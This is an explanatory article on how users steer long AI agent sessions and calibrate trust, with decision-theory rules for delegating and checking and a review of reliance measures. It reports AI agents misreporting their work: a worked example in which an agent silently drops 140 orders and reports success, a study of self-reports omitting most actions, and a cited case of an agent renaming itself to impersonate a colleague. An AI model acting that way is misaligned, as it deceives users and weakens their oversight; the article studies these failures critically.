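# Steering long AI agent sessions and calibrating trust in the results

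## What an agent session is and what it means to trust one well

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running commands or using a web browser. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition and notes that the field has not agreed on one. People now give agents jobs that run for minutes or hours and take dozens of actions. The user has to steer the job while it runs and decide at the end how far to trust the results. Engineers and psychologists studied how far to trust automated systems in cockpits, ships and factories long before language models existed, and much of today's vocabulary comes from their work.

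### One session, from request to result

Suppose the manager of a catering firm gives an agent a spreadsheet with two years of orders from six suppliers. She asks it to work out which suppliers are unreliable and to draft a page recommending which contract to end. Her message opens a turn, which is one user message and everything the agent does in response before it stops. The agent then follows the steps that Anthropic describes for Cowork, its agent for office work. It analyses the request, writes a plan, splits the job into subtasks, runs code in an isolated environment and delivers finished files.

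The plan has five lines: read the sheet, clean the dates, calculate each supplier's share of late deliveries, rank the suppliers, and write the page. She glances at it and approves. The agent opens the file with its first tool call, which is a single action taken through a tool. Another tool call runs a short script, which crashes because 140 orders have no delivery date. The agent drops those rows and runs the script again. It also decides, without asking, that "late" means more than a day after the promised date and that a small order counts as much as a large one. A record of these steps, called the trace, scrolls past in a side panel.

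Then the work stops at a permission request, a prompt that asks the user to allow or refuse one action. The agent asks to delete an old draft from the folder, and she allows it. (Anthropic says Cowork also needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes any file.) A few minutes later the page arrives with a closing message in which the agent says it has analysed the orders and checked the figures, and recommends dropping supplier D, which was late most often. That message is the self-report, the agent's own account of what it did and whether it worked.

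The first turn is over, but the session, which is the whole continuous piece of work, is not. The manager remembers that supplier B failed to deliver several times last winter, and the blank dates were orders that never came. Her request was underspecified, meaning that it left open a choice that mattered to her. The agent's arithmetic was right, but its choice made the worst supplier look punctual. She writes back to explain what the blank dates mean, and a second turn begins.

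### The moves open to a user

Steering is anything a user does to direct an agent's work. The manager could have done any of the following at different points in her session.

- Specify the job: give the goal, the limits and the meaning of doubtful terms before work starts. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, promises fewer corrections in return for more precise instructions, though it allows that a vague request can be useful for exploring.
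- Approve a plan, to catch a wrong approach before the agent has built anything on it. The same guide suggests skipping this step when the whole change would fit in one sentence.
- Approve actions one at a time, to stop a particular harmful step such as a deletion.
- Interrupt, which means stopping the agent in the middle of a turn, to supply a missing fact or to end work that has gone astray.
- Push back once the agent has stopped. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, a collection of logged coding sessions, sort pushback into corrections, rejections and reports of failure.
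- Check the result against something other than the agent's word, for instance by recounting one supplier's orders by hand.
- Restart, to get rid of a line of work whose early steps were bad. Anthropic's tips for heavy users of Claude Code advise going back to the plan the moment something goes wrong, in preference to correcting in midstream.

Products differ in how often they ask for approval. By default, Claude Code asks before every file write and every command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers therefore switch the checks off. An auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking each time, and Anthropic's version runs a classifier before each tool call to check for destructive actions. Cowork users can switch between manual and automatic approval during a session, according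 to Anthropic's guidance for business plans. A user who auto-approves gives up one kind of control and depends more on interrupting the agent and checking its work.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually does this kind of work. Trust is the user's belief or attitude about how far they can depend on the agent. Reliance is what the user does with the output, whether they accept, change or reject it. This distinction owes most to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which papers on AI agents still cite. They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

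Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The catering manager, with a meeting in ten minutes, may doubt the page and send it anyway. A questionnaire about trust therefore predicts reliance only loosely.

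It predicts even less about whether the reliance was right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. They define appropriate reliance as accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. They point out that a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad.

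Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call excess trust "overtrust" and insufficient trust "distrust", but they also say trust should be specific, which probably matters more for agents. A user might reasonably trust an agent's sums and distrust its decisions about which rows to leave out. Trust should also change as conditions change within a single job. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on long chains of edits to 52 kinds of professional document. With Python code, 17 of the 19 completed 20 edits essentially without loss. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met the same standard in only 11 of the 52 kinds, so no single level of trust in it would suit them all.

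Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. For the manager, that would be the last few pages the agent drafted for her and how they held up. Process is how the automation works and whether that suits the situation, which she would judge from the plan and the trace. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present job falls within what they intended. Here she would rely on her understanding that the product is meant for office analysis. They argue that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these bases and is easily shaken when it rests on only one.

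Many agent users seem to lack some of the grounds for trust. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily agent users at a large technology company, and most found the traces illegible. One participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it," but could not evaluate the agent's work at all, so that trust was based on almost no understanding of the agent's process.

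An older set of terms, from Parasuraman and Riley in 1997, describes how reliance on automation goes wrong. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions; the word doesn't imply ill intent. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people left to run it. Lee and See describe misuse by the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who didn't step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe disuse by some paper-mill operators, who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

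Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, because people ignore a warning that is usually wrong. Users may come to ignore permission requests for the same reason. If nearly every prompt concerns a harmless file write, a user has little reason to read the next one. The developers who bypass the checks entirely have stopped using a safeguard for much the same reason that operators stop responding to an alarm.

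### Why a session is harder to judge than an answer

The manager's trouble came from a choice she never saw, unlike a wrong date in a chatbot's reply, which is at least on the page. Data analysis involves many such hidden choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents on four models (two from Anthropic, two from the Qwen family) 4,946 times across three datasets. For each dataset, they gave every agent the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor judged 3,303 of the runs methodologically valid. Even in those runs, agents disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and on a dataset about television news and political views they disagreed about the direction of the effect. The differences came from ordinary decisions such as which variables to control for and how to pool years.

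The prompt's wording also affected the results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt openly encouraged hunting for a positive result than when it was sceptical. Few honest users would write such an encouraging prompt, and merely doubtful or hopeful wording made a modest difference. But *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that repeated runs can differ even with identical settings. Human analysts also reach different conclusions. In a well-known exercise, 20 of 29 teams found that football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 9 did not. The manager, however, receives only one page and can't see what other runs would have produced.

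Errors also build on one another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong column in an intermediate table affects every later step, leaving the output internally consistent but wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures this pattern using step-by-step labels on runs from software engineering and computer use. After a correct step, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of that increase may reflect difficulty rather than one error causing the next, since the comparison pools easy runs with hard ones, and an agent will make many mistakes on a task that is too hard for it either way. Most relevant to trust, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct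 on its own.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. In the same study, software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs where they had made a mistake, compared with 19% in computer use, where feedback was poorer. The software agents recovered because a failing test exposed the error, and a spreadsheet of suppliers has no such tests.

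Agents also do not always act on evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a Claude model to annotate each run. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because every run in the sample failed, the figures do not measure how often agents catch an early error. The paper also describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

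Finally, the agent writes the account of its own work. In the settings that Lee and See had in mind, a designer decided what the operator would see. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) divides the records of a coding session into the stated plan and the self-report, which the agent writes, and the log of tool calls, which the surrounding software keeps. In 5,851 real sessions, the self-report mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary should leave most things out, but the agent also chooses what to omit, and for the catering manager the omissions included the 140 dropped rows.

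### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories such as Lee and See's classify the ways reliance can fail and suggest what might help. Lee and See drew on autopilots and process controllers, so their theory still needs to be tested on agents. Research on measurement is narrower and establishes whether a study's numbers measure people's beliefs, their behaviour, or whether that behaviour was right.

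Simulations let researchers repeat a long job thousands of times with a known right answer. Laban and colleagues paired each editing instruction with its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger by expense category and then merging it again, so that a perfect model would return the original file. Three leading models of early 2026 lost about a quarter of the content on average over 20 such edits. But the simulation had no user who could notice errors, and the main experiment gave the models no tools. Such results also become outdated as models change, so they mean little without the date and the model names.

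Records of real use come from work with real stakes, but they show what people did more clearly than why. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept more of the agent's code in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of it, but they acknowledge that this could reflect better code or laxer scrutiny. The developers in their study had also opted in to public logging. Anthropic's usage study covers far more sessions, but from only one provider, and Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting it. Both sources lean heavily towards software, where tests catch errors that would go unnoticed in a spreadsheet.

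Comparing an agent's self-report with the log can show that the report is incomplete or false. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether it misled anyone, and they can also show that a design change causes people to rely on agents more appropriately. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. The experiments dealt with AI advice on decisions, which gives people much less to judge than a job of a hundred steps. Experiments on live agents tend to be small. Pu and colleagues had 16 people work with and without a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made unasked. With the panel, participants noticed choices they had never specified but also reported a heavier mental workload.

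## When delegating, asking and checking are worth the cost

Anything the catering manager might have done to steer her agent would have taken time. Writing a sentence about the blank dates takes a minute, and recounting one supplier's orders by hand might take an hour. Decision theory offers a way to weigh that time against the errors it prevents. An option's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the best option has the lowest expected cost. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to software assistants that act on guesses about what a user wants, and several papers from 2026 extend it to AI agents.

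### When an agent should ask

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the next step. Horvitz lists twelve principles for designing one, including that the program should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, ask when the answer would resolve a key uncertainty, and do less when it is unsure. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut estimated from a message's wording whether the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

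Horvitz starts with the probability that the user has some goal G, judging from the evidence. Call it g. The program can act (A) or not (¬A), and the user can have the goal or not (¬G), so there are four outcomes. Each has a utility u, a measure of its value to the user between 0 and 1. The expected utility of acting is

g · u(A,G) + (1 − g) · u(A,¬G)

Replacing A with ¬A gives the expected utility of doing nothing. The expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are straight lines when plotted against g, and they cross at a threshold above which acting is better. Asking the user adds a third line. Asking is usually better than a wrong action and worse than a right one, so it tends to have the highest expected utility in the middle of the range. The program should therefore do nothing below a lower threshold, ask between the two thresholds, and act above the higher one. Both thresholds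 depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for opening one should then be higher.

An agent in the middle of a job mostly has to choose between guessing and asking. Horvitz's approach then reduces to asking when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from interrupting. Suppose an agent is 85% confident about what the manager means by "late", a wrong guess would lead to 30 minutes of rework, and a question would take 2 minutes of her time. The expected loss from guessing is 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 95% confidence the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The two options break even at about 93% confidence.

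This version assumes that somebody will notice the wrong guess. If nobody does, the wrong supplier's contract could stay cancelled, and even 99% confidence might not justify guessing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this difference in its calculations. The value of a guess reflects the chance that the user will correct it only if the user, rather than the agent, decides when the exchange is over. Timing should matter too, because later work may depend on the guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical work all predicts such an effect but did not measure it.

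*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a general form of the rule. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its decision, and asks its question when that gain exceeds the burden on the user. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) later tested an adaptation of the method, with poor results. A language model listed up to five interpretations of the user's needs, proposed up to four questions, and predicted how much the reply to each would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation. Among approved questions, the rank correlation between the estimated value and a judge's rating was 0.00. Agents with a fixed budget of interruptions asked about as often as those using the estimates and earned 4.5 points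 more reward. This counts against the estimates more than against Horvitz's rule, because the adaptation measured only how much uncertainty a question would remove, not whether that uncertainty mattered.

It may be better for users to review some choices after the agent has finished. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) describe a teacher whose agent calculates the cost of aquarium tickets and assumes, without saying so, that every pupil lives in the state. They argue that stopping to ask about every such assumption is untenable, and propose that the agent finish the job and then show how other choices would have changed the result. The user still has to spend time reading about those alternatives.

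### A rule for delegating and checking

The same arithmetic can tell a user whether to hand over a job at all. The expected cost of delegating is

instructing + checking + (1 − p)[d · r + (1 − d) · L]

- p is the chance that the agent's result is right.
- d is the chance that the user's check catches an error, if there is one.
- r is the cost of rework after the user catches an error.
- L is the cost of an error that the user misses.

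Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supplier analysis would take the manager 4 hours by hand. Instructing the agent takes half an hour, and checking its page takes another half hour. Let the chance that the agent is right (p) be 0.8, the chance that the check catches an error (d) be 0.7, the time to redo the work after a caught error (r) be 4 hours, and the loss from an uncaught error (L) be the equivalent of 20 hours. The expected total for delegating with a check is then 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 × (2.8 + 6) = 2.76 hours. Without a check it is 0.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.5 hours, which is worse than doing the job herself, so delegating is worthwhile only if she checks the page.

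| Chance of success (p) | Delegate without checking | Delegate and check | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.70 hours | 1.09 hours | 4 hours |
| 0.95 | 1.50 hours | 1.44 hours | 4 hours |
| 0.80 | 4.50 hours | 2.76 hours | 4 hours |
| 0.60 | 8.50 hours | 4.52 hours | 4 hours |

A check is worthwhile when (1 − p) · d · (L − r) is greater than the cost of checking. Here, that means p must be below about 0.955. Delegating with a check is better than doing the work manually when p is above about 0.66.

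The rule assumes that the manager makes no mistakes in her own work, that rework always succeeds, and that she never rejects a correct page. The thresholds would shift if any of these assumptions were false.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar model in which workers also choose how hard to check. Extra effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The best policy is always one of three: work by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. In the basic model, a worker never gains by delegating only part of the time, so a small difference in checking skill can switch the best policy from one to another. The switch becomes gradual if the model adds a penalty that rises with the degree of delegation.

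Their more worrying result concerns managers who don't bear the full loss from a missed error. Suppose a missed error loses the manager's firm 20 hours but loses her only 6. With the other numbers unchanged, she expects to lose 1.7 hours if she skips the check and 1.92 if she does it, so it is rational for her to skip it. The firm's expected loss is then 4.5 hours, on a job she could have done by hand in 4. Huang and colleagues show that a more capable AI can make this problem worse, because it leads people who are poor at checking to delegate work they would otherwise have done by hand.

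Huang and colleagues also show how one could estimate the model's numbers from real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the expert labels in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI help, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. AI help cut the average time per case by about a third. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the assisted clinician matched the labels in only one more case than the AI alone, so the 9% is little more than an example of the calculation. The researchers say that the exercise does not validate the model.

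### Why people skip checks

If the rule roughly describes behaviour, people should check more when checking takes less effort or errors do more harm. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with 731 people in five studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explaining an AI's answer did not stop people from accepting wrong ones, and some researchers blamed cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, and that people skip checking an explanation because it often takes about as much effort as doing the task.

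Participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on 6 of 30 test mazes in the standard version. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the suggested path highlighted. With the exit alone, over-reliance was higher on 25 × 25 mazes than on 10 × 10 ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference at either size, although the researchers had predicted a reduction at 25 × 25. Highlighting did reduce over-reliance on 50 × 50 mazes, where tracing a highlighted path is far easier than searching for one. Presenting the same path as written directions removed the benefit. In another study, larger payments for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

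These results show that people respond to costs and rewards in the direction the theory predicts, but not that they weigh them correctly. The failed prediction suggests that the saving has to be large before behaviour changes. Testing on mazes also makes the method look better than it is, because a highlighted path that crosses a wall is visibly wrong, whereas the manager's page gave no sign of the 140 dropped rows.

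*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same account to programmers who skim an agent's code changes. Shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful. The paper proposes making the agent's claims easy to challenge, but acknowledges that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks.

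### Long jobs and checkpoints

So far p has been a single number for a whole job. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right regardless of the earlier steps. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Raising that to 90% would require a chance of about 99.8% per step.

This is the basic argument for checkpoints, places where someone checks the work before the agent continues. If the only check is a perfect one at the end, and any error means a complete restart, the agent would run 137 steps on average to get one clean result. With a perfect check after every ten steps, and restarts only from the last checkpoint passed, the average falls to 61, but the average number of checks rises from about three to about six.

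Restarts achieve less in practice. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough to fix 35. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A user who restarts usually has to change the instructions as well.

The calculation also assumes that steps are independent, which they aren't. Agents can notice and repair errors, so one bad step doesn't necessarily ruin a job. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much recovery matters with a model whose inputs are also made up. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of permanent failure. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run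 has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recovered from errors in desktop work, much of it spread across several applications. The researchers replayed failed runs to a point at or after the decisive error and let the same model continue. GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of these positions and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. None of the six models tested recovered from a position 25 steps after the error, when the relevant screenshot was no longer among the 20 the agent could see. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out mistakes that agents fixed on the way to success. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a fresh start. Newer models have since replaced GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

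Most of the errors were mistakes of perception, planning or stopping, which stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. Similarly, in *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, most agents eventually got past explicit errors but struggled when no error signal prompted them. Hu and colleagues also found that a hint naming the step and application where the trouble began raised recovery nearly three times as much as a bare warning that something was wrong. This suggests that pushback works much better when the user can say where the mistake is.

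Errors can also make further errors more likely, as the step-by-step labels of Rahman and colleagues suggest. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that models that used recent incidents predicted new ones in agent records better than models that ignored them. If incidents do cluster this way, a user who finds one error should check the next few steps more closely, then return to lighter checking after a stretch without errors.

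It is less clear whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a job goes on. Researchers often measure a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, found that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, proposed a constant risk per minute of human work, which predicts that they would be about three times shorter. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably declines during a task.

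*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon curves can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately easy. The average risk can therefore seem to fall with length even if it is constant or rising within each task. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, using a synthetic task with checkable steps. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions, so a step's chance of success can depend on the size of the whole job. Time-horizon curves alone give a user no reason to put all the checks at the start.

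### Which steps to keep in human hands

A user can also automate some parts of a job and keep others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At levels in between, a machine may act only with approval, or act unless a person stops it in time. Parasuraman and his colleagues judge a design first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. Under this scheme, the manager might let the agent read and calculate freely but decide herself which rows to leave out.

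The scheme is more useful for describing designs than for predicting how people will use them. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with its critics that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists task characteristics that bear on delegation, and several correspond to terms in the formula. Verifiability affects d and the cost of checking, reversibility affects the cost of fixing an error, and criticality affects L. The paper also points out that close monitoring of high-stakes work may cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper.

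*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) addresses what share of an agent's actions a person should review when unreviewed errors spread. In one hypothetical example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a little under a third of the cost of reviewing it. The best policy would be to review nothing if errors didn't spread, but because they do, it is to review about a fifth of the actions.

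That model treats all actions alike, but a user shouldn't. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends moving review time from modules that already work reliably to those where it improves quality most. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) puts checkpoints before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, since checking after a payment or a sent message is too late. In the manager's session, the agent did the opposite, asking before it deleted an old draft but not before it dropped 140 orders.

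### Finding out p and d

Users seldom know either number, and a figure from one job may not apply to the next, as Laban and colleagues found with different kinds of documents. Users' chances of catching an error also vary, and their confidence is a poor guide to those chances. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects.

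Mistaken estimates can reverse the decision. If the manager believes that p is 0.97 when it is really 0.8, she will skip the check and spend 4.5 hours instead of the 1.1 she expected. If she is right about p but her check catches only 20% of errors, delegating with a check takes 4.36 hours, and she should have done the work herself. In Huang and colleagues' model, people also delegate unwisely more often when they overestimate the AI, and do too much by hand when they underestimate it.

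For recurring work, an organisation can estimate p by trial. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts grade the AI's output on pilot tasks, and that the organisation use their verdicts to set a rule for which later outputs to release without review and which to send to a human expert. But a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. Sixteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, and in the worked example checked delegation is not worthwhile below 66%.

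A user can't pilot a one-off job, so they have more control over d than over p. The manager could have asked the agent to report how many orders it read and how many it used, then compared the first number with the number of orders in the spreadsheet. She would have spotted a gap of 140 in a few seconds.

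## How trust and reliance are measured

A user can misjudge how reliable an agent is, or judge it correctly on average and still accept the wrong results. Researchers need different measures to detect each problem. Most existing measures come from experiments in which an AI gives one piece of advice at a time.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Most of these experiments follow the judge-advisor design, which psychologists first used to study how people take advice from one another. The judge is the person who has to decide, and the advisor is another person or, in recent work, an AI. The judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter compares all three answers with the correct one.

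*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used this design with 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. People often agree with an AI before they see its advice, so experimenters need the first answer to tell whether the AI influenced the final one.

Two simple measures apply when the answers are categories such as "genuine" and "fake". The agreement fraction is the share of all the user's final answers that match the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer.

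When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the catering manager guesses that a supplier made 40 late deliveries, an AI says 80, and she settles on 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. The fraction has no value if her first answer already equals the advice, and it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 if she overshoots the advice or moves away from it. (Anyone who looks the formula up should know that the appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints it upside down.)

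The weight of advice measures how much advice influenced someone, whether or not it helped. The manager's weight is 0.75 regardless of the true number. If the true number is 80, she has cut her error from 40 to 10. If it is 45, she has raised her error from 5 to 25.

Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it, and that earlier research found less over-reliance when people decided alone first. Their participants rarely switched answers, perhaps partly because of this design.

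### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Suppose the manager goes through 100 supplier invoices and judges whether each is correct or incorrect. She then sees an AI's verdict on each invoice and makes a final decision. These are invented results:

| First answers | Invoices | Final answer matches the AI's | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 30 | 24 | 24 |
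| Only the manager is right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Both are right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 73 |

Her agreement fraction is 90%, but this overstates how much she deferred to the AI, because they agreed on 60 of those 90 invoices from the start. She switched to the AI's answer on 30 of the 40 invoices where they first disagreed, so her switch fraction is 75%. Neither fraction measures whether she switched on the right invoices.

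Schemmer and colleagues therefore propose a measure with two parts. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switches to the AI's answer when the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. For the manager, that is 24/30 = 0.8. Relative self-reliance is how often the user keeps their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. For her, that is 4/10 = 0.4. She accepts most of the good advice she needs, but she also follows most of the bad advice.

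A single rate would not show this. If she had followed the AI on all 30 invoices where only the AI was right and on none of the 10 where only she was right, she would have scored a perfect 1 on both parts. If she had followed it on 20 of those 30 and on all 10 of the others, she would have scored 0.67 and 0. Her switch fraction would have been 75% and her agreement fraction 90% in both cases.

A person who switches at random on 75% of disagreements will score about 0.75 for AI reliance and 0.25 for self-reliance. Random switching always produces scores that add up to about 1, so the manager's total of 1.2 shows only a modest ability to tell good advice from bad.

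This comparison casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' conclusions. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to the AI's answer in 28% of those cases and in only 30% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch. Other participants, who saw the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict, switched in 39% of cases when the advice was good and 31% when it was bad. The task was hard, since participants working alone got only about 55% of the reviews right.

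Improving one part of the measure can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by somewhere between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When most of the advice is right, the overall rate can rise just because people accept more advice, whether right or wrong.

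### One pattern of behaviour, several rates of over-reliance

To turn over-reliance and under-reliance into rates, a researcher has to choose what to divide by, and researchers choose differently. Here are the manager's rates under three formulas in use:

| Divide by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases where the AI was wrong (or right) | 21/25 = 84% | 6/75 = 8% |
| The same, leaving out cases where the user agreed from the start | 6/10 = 60% | 6/30 = 20% |
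| All initial disagreements | 6/40 = 15% | 6/40 = 15% |

The 84% is the most useful figure for deciding whether a check is worthwhile. She caught only 4 of the AI's 25 errors, so her chance of catching an error (d in the delegation formula) was 16%. The 60% isolates the harm done by the AI's influence, because it leaves out the 15 invoices she would have got wrong anyway. The 15% comes from a formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix and depends on both her behaviour and the number of times she and the AI happened to disagree.

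Their review shows that the field is far from having a common measure. Of the 22 experiments, 10 judged reliance by whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and 2 used a scheme that grades the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. The approaches also differ in how they classify the same event. If the user and the AI are both wrong at first and the user ends up right, this counts as "appropriate reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial under-reliance" under another, and is left out of Schemmer and colleagues' approach.

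Studies measure reliance inconsistently, which makes it harder to tell which design changes help. Raees and Papangelis found that design changes improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, reduced it in five and had no clear effect in six. Differences in measurement may explain some of that disagreement.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar variety of measures. Some researchers report reliance on good and bad advice separately, others combine the two into a sum or a ratio, and still others measure only whether the person does better with the AI than alone. Under Schemmer and colleagues' stricter test, reliance is appropriate only if the pair does better than either would alone. The manager fails this test because she gets 73 invoices right with the AI's advice, more than the 55 she would get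 alone but fewer than the AI's 75. Compared with the AI alone, she gained four invoices by rejecting bad advice and lost six by rejecting good advice.

### How often people follow an AI, and when

The manager did slightly worse than the AI alone, which suggests she should have followed it more, but 21 of her 27 errors came from accepting a wrong verdict, which suggests she should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found contradictions like this in published experiments and attributed them to the usual definition of appropriate reliance.

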